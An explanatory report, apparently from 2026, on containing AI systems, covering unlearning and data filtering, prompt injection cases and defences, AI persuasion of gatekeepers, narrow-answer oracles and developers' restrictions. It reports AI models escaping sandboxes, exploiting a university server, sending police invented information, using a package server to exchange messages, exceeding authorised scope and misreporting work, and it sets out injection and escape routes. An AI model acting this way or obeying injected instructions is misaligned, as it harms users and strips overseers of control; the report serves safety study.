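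Unlearning usually doesn't remove knowledge from a model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. They did this without teaching the models the tested facts again, so the models must still have contained most of them. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the protection unlearning provides could disappear when they retrained a model on unrelated text, so a developer who retrains a model for ordinary reasons might bring the knowledge back by accident.

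Three studies compared how much retraining it took to undo filtering and unlearning:

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Retraining needed to undo filtering, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology relevant to weapons | More than 10 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | About 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 times for document filtering, 13 times for the best token filtering |

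Newer methods do better by intervening during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. Undoing this in their largest model, which had about a billion parameters, took 2.09 million tokens of retraining, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in this one, with little loss of general ability.

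Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens the model had been trained on. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi counted the retraining needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it learns much medicine.

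Most of these studies assume an outsider who has a copy of the model and can retrain it at will, as anyone can with an open-weight model. A developer that keeps its model private controls any further training, so resistance to retraining matters less than whether the knowledge is really absent. A model trained on filtered data would have to get the knowledge from somewhere else, whereas an unlearned model may still contain it even if tests suggest otherwise.

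### Inference from scattered hints

Filters remove text about a subject, but a model may be able to piece the subject together from what is left. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from training documents that were meant to be in English but occasionally contained a few French words.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference directly in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they gave an unnamed city a code number and trained a model on statements of its distance from other cities. No single statement identified the city, but distances from three known cities would usually be enough to locate it. The trained model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

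A filter for the name "Paris" would have removed nothing from those statements. Each was harmless alone, and most filters assess documents one at a time.

But the experiment made inference easy. Its training data contained many clear hints about one hidden fact, while hints in real data would be rarer and mixed with errors. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to infer something complex. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from filtered data. Larger models should be better at combining hints, so an answer based on today's models might not hold for later ones.

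### Knowledge supplied during use

A model can also use information it never learned if someone gives it that information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about potentially dangerous biology, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. Their filtered models answered the questions well when given the summaries. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use a scientific text.

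Some unlearning methods helped here, because they disrupt a model's handling of the subject even when the answer is in the text it is given. Combining one of these methods with filtering protected better than either alone. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested held when an attacker could both retrain the model and supply the text.

They point out that anybody who can search for a dangerous text could read it without the model's help, so the model might add little. That is some comfort if the worry is a person with bad intentions, but less if the system might itself act on what it reads. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had read a paper about the test they were taking, and their beliefs about how the test was scored helped lead them to Hugging Face.

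For filtering to last, a developer also has to filter everything the model will read later. OpenAI's store of saved web pages makes this possible during training, but only if somebody removes the relevant pages. An agent's memory needs filtering too, since something the agent reads once may stay in its notes for months. Because a model can use facts it looks up, a developer can also keep sensitive ones in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users.

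### Transfer from another model

Developers often train models on text written by other models. A filter can find text that openly explains how to break into a server, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a less visible kind of transfer, which they called *Subliminal Learning*.

In an experiment reported in "Subliminal Learning", researchers made one model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Bad behaviour was passed on in the same way, and the effect also appeared when the first model wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers.

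The two models have to share a base, meaning they started from the same or very similar parameters. When Cloud and colleagues used models with different bases, the effect generally disappeared. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start out the same, a small training step that makes the second imitate the first on any text, even text unrelated to the trait, also moves its parameters towards the first model's. A model with a different base processes the same numbers differently, so imitation doesn't move its parameters in the same direction.

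The main experiments tested preferences and behaviour, such as favouring owls, which are very different from knowing how to attack a server. In a small experiment with image networks, however, some ability to recognise handwritten digits passed to a network trained without images of digits. It is therefore risky to filter one model's data and then train it on the outputs of an unfiltered model with the same base, even if those outputs look harmless. Developers can avoid the known form of the problem by using a teacher model with a different base.

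### A system that knows nothing of people or computers

Some proposals go much further than removing a few dangerous subjects. Chalmers wanted no information about humans to leak into his simulated worlds. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, gave reasons to develop advanced AI without detailed models of people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described "STEM AI", a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics.

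Limiting what a system learns could help contain it because both main ways of escaping require knowledge. To persuade a person to release it, a system has to know that people exist and what might persuade them. To exploit a flaw in its sandbox, it has to know something about how computers work. A system that lacked both kinds of knowledge might be unable to escape, however well it could reason. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017, is a rough example. It learned the board game Go from the rules alone and beat every earlier version of AlphaGo, but getting even better at Go seems unlikely to teach it that people exist.

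Keeping out every hint would still be difficult. A collection of engineering problems shows what the people who wrote it want to build and which materials they have. Even counting in tens might suggest that they have ten fingers. Some proponents would therefore use only data that would be just as likely if a very different creature had built the AI in a universe with different physics.

The system might also learn about the computer it runs on. To prevent this, proponents would take away its clock, its network connection and any source of random numbers, so that its programs gave the same results on any machine. Rare hardware errors would still occur. If an error changed the number 5 to 1,029, the difference would be 1,024, which is 2 to the tenth power. This would hint that the machine stores numbers in binary. The system could therefore still learn a little about its hardware, though far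 from enough to escape.

The larger objection is that such a system couldn't do most of what people want from AI, because that work requires knowledge of humans, computers, or both. It might prove theorems, which a proof assistant could check. But finding a cancer drug would require knowing a great deal of chemistry and human biology. Designing a faster processor that somebody could manufacture would require knowing how existing processors and factories work, and how people plan to use the new one.

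This kind of sandbox would prevent a system from doing many tasks that an ordinary model can do. Some proponents say that it barely reduces performance, which may be true of running speed. But a developer would be giving up the broad knowledge that makes language models valuable, and competitors would have little reason to do the same. The proposal looks workable for formal mathematics and perhaps a few narrow design problems, but it isn't a way to contain a general assistant.

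A more modest version would remove only what a model might use against its overseers. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material on how people test and monitor AI systems, including honeypots, which are traps that give a system a chance to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research on how an AI could effectively deceive people or sabotage their work. If the filtering worked, a system would be less able to tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test would be better evidence of how it behaves in real use.

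Neither group tested the idea, and there is some reason to expect mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. So a filter might hide how a particular monitor works without making a model less likely to try to deceive it.

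### Missing facts and missing abilities

A system can learn some facts, such as the date of a battle or a randomly chosen password, only by observation or from somebody who knows them. It can work out others by reasoning from what it already knows. For example, a student who has never seen the formula for the area of a triangle can find it by cutting a rectangle in half diagonally.

This may be partly why filtering has worked fairly well in biology, where reasoning can't easily replace an experiment. Software suits filtering less well, because a system that can read a program's code may find flaws in it that nobody has ever described. In the Trail of Bits test, GPT 5.6-Cyber used several zero-days to escape. Removing every published account of past escapes from its training data might have made it a worse hacker, but it couldn't have hidden those flaws.

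Text that teaches an ability is also harder to find in the training data. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects text *related* to medicine, whereas the ideal filter would remove whatever makes a model better at it. Some text that improves the model could pass the filter because it doesn't mention the subject. For hacking, that could include ordinary programming exercises. They teach the careful reasoning about code that an attacker needs, but removing them all would leave a model that can't program.

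A small improvement in reasoning can make a system much better at working out knowledge it lacks. Suppose working out a missing technique takes 100 steps, all of which have to be right. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in about 90%. Real problems allow some errors and corrections, but the example shows why a gap in knowledge that limits a small model may not limit a much more capable one.

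The researchers who developed these filters share this concern. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, but they warn that the trend could reverse if large models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through, or from a few that they find by searching. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question on the forum LessWrong, raises the same doubt about removable neurons.

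Filtering could still help against a system that can rebuild the knowledge removed. Rathi and Radford argue that such a system would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give monitors more to notice. This depends on monitors being able to follow the reasoning, which is already harder with OpenAI's Astra model.

The safest facts to withhold are those about the container itself, such as its passwords, the addresses of nearby machines and the location of its alarms. There are few of them, the developer can choose many of them at random, and they don't have to appear in any training data. A system can't work out a random password by reasoning, however capable it is, but it can still use one it finds in a file or on another machine it is allowed to reach.

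## Whether a connected system can be both useful and confined

A developer can keep a password out of a model's training data, but an agent that does somebody's work usually needs that person's files and accounts, and often has to deal with other people. Each connection makes the agent more useful and increases the damage it could do. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access had since become routine and made its developers more productive. Anthropic thinks that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access.

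### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic contains its three main products differently, depending on what each needs to reach and how much its users know about computers.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach by default | Blast radius | What users have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, a chat service that can run code | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from the current session | Very small | Almost nothing |
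| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's own system | It can read files and change those in its working folder, but has no network | The working folder, or more if the user allows exceptions | Commands that need an exception |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has chosen | Those folders, until the user connects other services | Which folders and services to connect |

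Code running in Claude.ai never touches the user's computer, and its files last only for one session. This protects the user well, but it also means the agent can't repair a program on the user's laptop.

Claude Code has to work on the user's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, perhaps because most were harmless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw, so they may fail to notice a harmful command after approving many harmless ones.

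Anthropic therefore added the sandbox, which lets the agent work mostly without interruption inside its boundary. Permission requests fell by 84%. In this case a firmer boundary made the product more convenient, so confinement and usefulness don't always conflict.

Most office workers can't judge whether a command is safe, so Claude Cowork relies on a fixed boundary rather than their judgment. Users can also let the agent read and edit a folder without letting it delete anything, which limits the damage it can do and barely interferes with ordinary work.

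The virtual machine caused other problems. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside it, but if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the part that interacts with the user outside and kept the agent's code inside. It also moved out some connectors, the programs that link an agent to other tools and data, partly because they had to work with software on the user's computer. Companies also pointed out that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

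### What an allowlist entry permits

Claude Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included their address. An outsider then reported that if a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, Claude could follow them and upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the files still got out because the network filter checked where the data was going, and Claude was allowed to contact that address.

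This is why Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address. Access granted for one purpose can be used for another. For example, OpenAI's agents had permission to fetch software from a package server, and before the Hugging Face breach they used the server to exchange messages.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a program that checks each request and rejects any that doesn't carry the session's own credentials. An operator could be stricter and permit only certain functions, such as downloading but not uploading, but someone has to learn what each service can do and update the rules when it changes. If ten permitted addresses offer 50 functions each, ten short entries give the agent 500 permissions, although it may need only 20.

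### Why trusted tools can deliver hostile instructions

The attack through Cowork was a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking.

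The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no fixed division between them. A word processor's code is separate from the letter somebody is typing, so the program doesn't treat a sentence in the letter as a command. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four popular agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same stream.

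Checking the tool that fetches the text doesn't solve the problem. A connector to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, will deliver a project description that an attacker wrote even when the connector works exactly as it should. The user has good reason to trust the connector, but that is no reason to trust the description. Anthropic adds that the owner of a remote tool can change how it behaves after the user has approved it.

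Reports from other agents carry the same risk. A developer might have one agent read web pages and report to a second agent that has more access. This can protect the second agent if the reports contain only simple facts, such as a price or a date. But if the first agent passes on a hidden instruction, the second may be more likely to follow it, because the developer has told it to trust messages from inside the system.

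An agent's memory can also make an injection last. If the agent saves a malicious instruction in its notes, it will read that instruction again when the next session starts. Investigators may find little evidence afterwards, because the log can record only that the agent took a permitted action.

### How well models resist

The best models now ignore most injected instructions. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, compares them publicly in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in the late 2026 results, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. Anthropic's models did almost as well as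 Gemini. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the success rate at 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Progress has been quick. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced figures for a similar test in July. Attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for the previous version and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With one try against Opus 5, they succeeded 0.2% of the time. The two sets of results may not be directly comparable, so the small difference between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon means little.

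These rates mean a low risk for each user, but attackers who target many users would still succeed against some. If attackers had 15 tries against each of 1,000 companies and succeeded against 2.3% of them, 23 companies would have a hijacked agent.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent was processing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 did not fail in any of 129 browser-use scenarios. This is an excellent result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully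 solved.

Filters outside the model can catch some of what it misses, but they can also discard material the agent needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of a detector that discards any email or document it flags as suspicious. During one kind of attack, a small model with this detector finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

The same researchers had more success training the model to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request. The model then completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. Attackers who could rewrite their instructions about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen for being vulnerable. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers got past 12 recent defences by adapting to them.

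### Separating instructions from data

Another approach is to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it for agents that look at a screen and click on things:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a complete plan in advance, including what to do if, for example, a cookie notice appears.
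2. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions from the plan, such as where the search box is. It can't add steps to the plan.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It uses the second model's answers to fill in details and to choose between branches that the planner has already written.

Suppose a user wants to know a museum's opening hours, and the museum's website contains a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. The second model may read the instruction and even try to follow it. But the plan has no step for sending email, so the files stay where they are.

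This protection greatly reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Foerster and colleagues tested the design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. The protected agent completed 31 (28%) on the first try and 62 (57%) at least once in five tries. The higher figure assumes that somebody can tell which try worked, and an agent may not get another try after a mistake such as buying the wrong train ticket.

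The agent completes fewer tasks because the planner has to prepare for a screen it never sees. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four in an earlier test where agents used simpler tools. The quality of the planning model affected the results most, so the drop would probably be smaller with newer models.

An attacker can still deceive the second model. A fake cookie notice, for example, could lead it to click an advertisement, because the plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind, and both could get past the extra checks they had added. The attacker can only misdirect steps that are already in the plan, which rules out many of the worst outcomes but not all. If the plan includes a payment, the attacker might be able to change who receives it.

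Some tasks don't fit this design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, the planner can't write the plan without reading the email.

Google takes a less strict approach with its Gemini agents. They run in small virtual machines, and several programs check incoming text for hidden instructions. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that fixed rules also limit which web addresses an agent can open or send information to, because no detector catches every hidden instruction. The agent should also ask the user before it does anything with serious consequences.

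### People as a way out

People can carry hostile instructions past all these barriers. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an internal test by sending an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary steps with an instruction to send the employee's login details for a cloud service to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 tries. The instruction came from Claude's own user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped the attack.

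In that test one person tricked another, and a contained AI might do the same to the people guarding it. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a series of role-playing trials, was an early attempt to find out whether this could work. He and a volunteer gatekeeper exchanged text messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky couldn't offer a real-world reward, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing words that released the AI didn't count.

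Yudkowsky ran the experiment five times. The first two gatekeepers, in 2002, let him out. Three more people later bet thousands of dollars that he couldn't persuade them, and he won one of these games and lost two.

The participants agreed to keep the conversations secret, which greatly limits what anyone else can learn from them. Yudkowsky may have found an argument that would work on a trained guard. Or he may have persuaded the volunteers that losing the game would draw attention to the dangers of AI, which would not help a real AI. Without the transcripts, nobody can check which argument he used or train gatekeepers to resist it. The results show that some people will change their minds after saying they wouldn't, but three releases in five games are very weak evidence of how often this would happen with professional guards and real consequences.

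*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and gives better evidence about AI persuasion in general. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and first published the study in June 2026. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

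The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. On average, they moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved opinions another 4.6 points beyond that. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 payment to charity. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

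The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Messages with more factual claims were also more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. A developer could therefore make a contained system less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages, much as Lampson proposed limiting the rate at which a program could leak information. Even with these limits, the AI was still about as persuasive as an elite debater.

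Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but containment can fail if a gatekeeper makes just one bad decision during the conversation.

Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were talking to strangers about public policy and had no duty to resist, whereas an engineer might lose their job for disabling a barrier. A developer can also require two people to approve any new access, ideally with only one of them reading the system's messages. The study makes it unwise to rely on a guard's willpower, but it did not test anything like an escape or measure how often a careful organisation would give in.

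### Oracles and ten-bit answers

If conversation gives an AI too much influence, its developers could let it answer only narrow questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom explored this idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which discusses oracles, AIs that affect the world only through their answers. They would keep the oracle physically isolated and could reset it after each question, so that it couldn't gradually learn about the people asking.

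An oracle that answers in essays could still try to persuade its readers, so its developers might allow only multiple-choice answers. Suppose chemists have 1,000 candidate drugs and ask the oracle which to test first. It may reply only with a number from 1 to 1,000. The most information such a reply can carry is:

log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97 bits

This is about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that written English carries roughly one bit per letter. By that measure, a 294-word reply like those in the persuasion study carries about 1,500 bits, or 150 times as much. The chemists should also receive every answer after the same delay, because otherwise the timing could carry extra information.

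A ten-bit answer can be very useful. If each drug takes a week to test, testing all 1,000 would take about 19 years, and a good answer might save most of that time. But the limit that keeps the oracle from arguing for its own release also keeps it from explaining its choice, suggesting a drug that isn't on the list, or warning the chemists that their whole approach is wrong.

A short answer can still do harm. If five of the 1,000 drugs are poisonous, a random choice would be poisonous 0.5% of the time, but a hostile oracle could pick a poisonous one every time. The chemists would therefore have to test the drug as carefully as if they had chosen it themselves.

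Small answers also add up. Twenty such answers a day would carry about 73,000 bits in a year, or roughly 15,000 words of English. Resetting the oracle makes it much harder to spread a plan over many answers, but the oracle then can't learn from the chemists' results unless they include them in the next question.

### Which tasks tolerate tight confinement

Tight confinement suits tasks for which people can supply everything in advance and can check the result more easily than they could produce it.

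| Task | What the system needs | A workable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | The problem and known mathematics | No network, with a proof assistant checking the output |
| Choosing from a list of drugs or designs | A fixed set of data | One number per question |
| Fixing a program | A copy of the code and its tests | A sandbox without a network, with a programmer reviewing the changes |
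| Researching a subject online | Current pages written by strangers | Reading only, with no access to private files |
| Managing somebody's email | Private messages, strangers' text and a way to reply | Drafts only, or a short list of recipients |
| Negotiating or giving personal advice | Free conversation | Limits on time and on what the system can agree to |

Some safety testing belongs near the top of the table. If a program runs the test and reports only a pass rate to the nearest per cent, the result carries less than seven bits of information, and nobody has to read what the system wrote. Researchers who want to understand why the system failed will need to read more and accept more risk.

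An email agent is hard to confine because it has private information, reads text from strangers, and can send messages out. Taking away any one of these makes a prompt injection much less dangerous. A research agent with no private files has few secrets to reveal, and an email agent that can't send anything has a much harder time revealing them. But an agent needs all three to run someone's inbox.

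How much freedom such an agent should have depends partly on whether people could undo its mistakes. Willison (2026) thinks recent training has made injection much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage. In the case he was discussing, about 6,000 attempted attacks had all failed. If future attackers were no more skilled than those, fewer than one in 2,000 of their attempts would probably succeed, but a more skilled attacker might succeed on the first try.

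An agent that only drafts email avoids most irreversible mistakes, because its user decides what to send. But the user has to read every draft, and Anthropic's experience with permission requests suggests that people will read less carefully as the number of drafts grows.

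## Whether developers and governments keep restrictions that cost them

A user who gets tired of reviewing an agent's email drafts can let it send them unsupervised. Developers can also relax their own restrictions, with much more money at stake. If the competition argument is right, they will loosen the restrictions that slow them down, especially when a rival is close. In 2026, developers loosened some restrictions, but they also accepted delays that the simplest version of the argument doesn't predict.

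Many of the year's restrictions limited who could use a model rather than what the model could reach, so they weren't containment in the strict sense. But they cost developers sales, so they help show what developers are willing to give up.

### Commitments and access that loosened

The best evidence for the competition argument is a change of policy at Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of stronger models to safeguards, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the race model, in which a team with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions.

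The change has a reasonable defence. If one company stops while its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and a pledge that the company would break under pressure gives false comfort. But outsiders could hold Anthropic to the old pledge much more easily than to one that depends on how far ahead the company thinks it is.

Anthropic also quickly widened access to its strongest models. In April it considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and limited access to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, but with filters that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology.

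Anthropic had said that wider release would become appropriate once defenders had hardened critical systems. Two months was not enough time for that, and in August Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were still warning that organisations had only months to prepare. The June release therefore depended on the filters working rather than on better defences. Competitive pressure may have prompted the release, or Anthropic may simply have trusted the filters it had built.

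Later changes to the filters are similarly hard to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both claims could be true. If a filter blocks 100 requests and 80 of them are harmless, it could stop blocking 55 of the harmless ones and still block all 20 harmful ones. To check Anthropic's claim, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses.

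Access to Mythos has grown as well. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations to apply for access through two recently expanded vetting programmes. Business customers who haven't gone through the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that searches code for flaws, which gives them much of the model's defensive value without direct access to it.

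Agents inside the companies have gained freedom too. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier. OpenAI withdrew one model from internal use, then brought it back on a limited scale. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI made the first version of the new controls deliberately conservative and later adjusted them to interrupt work less. Removing pointless interruptions is fine, but a long series of such adjustments could eliminate a restriction without anybody deciding to remove it.

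### A president against brakes and an overnight ban

Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

His government had nevertheless imposed one of the year's most costly restrictions. On 12 June, days after the release of Fable 5, it applied export controls that immediately barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use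 of export controls on advanced AI.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. According to Fortune (2026), US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the US government still has no set process for approving such models.

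The episode shows that a government can stop a leading product overnight. It is weaker evidence that this government would require containment, because the order dealt with who could use the models, not what an agent could connect to.

### How long the restrictions lasted

| Restriction | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models kept from the public | April to June | Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters |
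| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days in June | The government lifted them after talks with Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pause in training models for release | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest training run | Until 28 August | New security requirements were in place |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Unclear |
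| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days, to 1 October | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents, followed by repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Never released | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Limits on Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Since September | Still in force, and stricter in GPT-6.2 |
| OpenAI's offline training | Since before 20 September | Still in force |
| Anthropic's wider limits on live internet in internal tests | Announced 9 October | Still in force when announced, with no end date |

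OpenAI's summer pause stopped only some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays" this pause caused to research. The company then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart. In mid-August, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

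The new monitoring also costs money for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Paying this cost is in some ways better evidence of restraint than a two-week pause, because the cost is continual and a rival could decide not to pay it.

In September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent got out of its restricted training environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and restarted training on 1 October.

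According to The Tribune, OpenAI said that its testers hadn't found an easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. This doesn't rule out a difficult way, or an easy one that monitors would notice, and noticing an agent helps only if people then stop it quickly.

OpenAI also judged for itself when its defences were good enough. Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, saw some of these defences in a separate pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

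The September pause is over, but OpenAI still keeps its most advanced models offline for training, a restriction it imposed before the September escape. This is a burden. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI explained in September that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI as saying it has also set aside substantial computing power to keep attacking its own barriers, and that the results will help it decide whether training can proceed.

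Engadget reports that OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company didn't explain what those safeguards would be. Without a published condition, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI restored access because its safeguards improved or because it was falling behind competitors.

Anthropic made a similar change in October, after reviewing old records and finding more cases of Claude misusing live websites. In one, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online tool, found a flaw in the tool and used it to run commands on the server. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic expanded its restrictions on live internet access across its internal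 evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Companies use scores on such evaluations to advertise their models, so this restriction also has a commercial cost.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best single piece of evidence against the competition argument. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company held it back because it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was unhappy with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its work to users.

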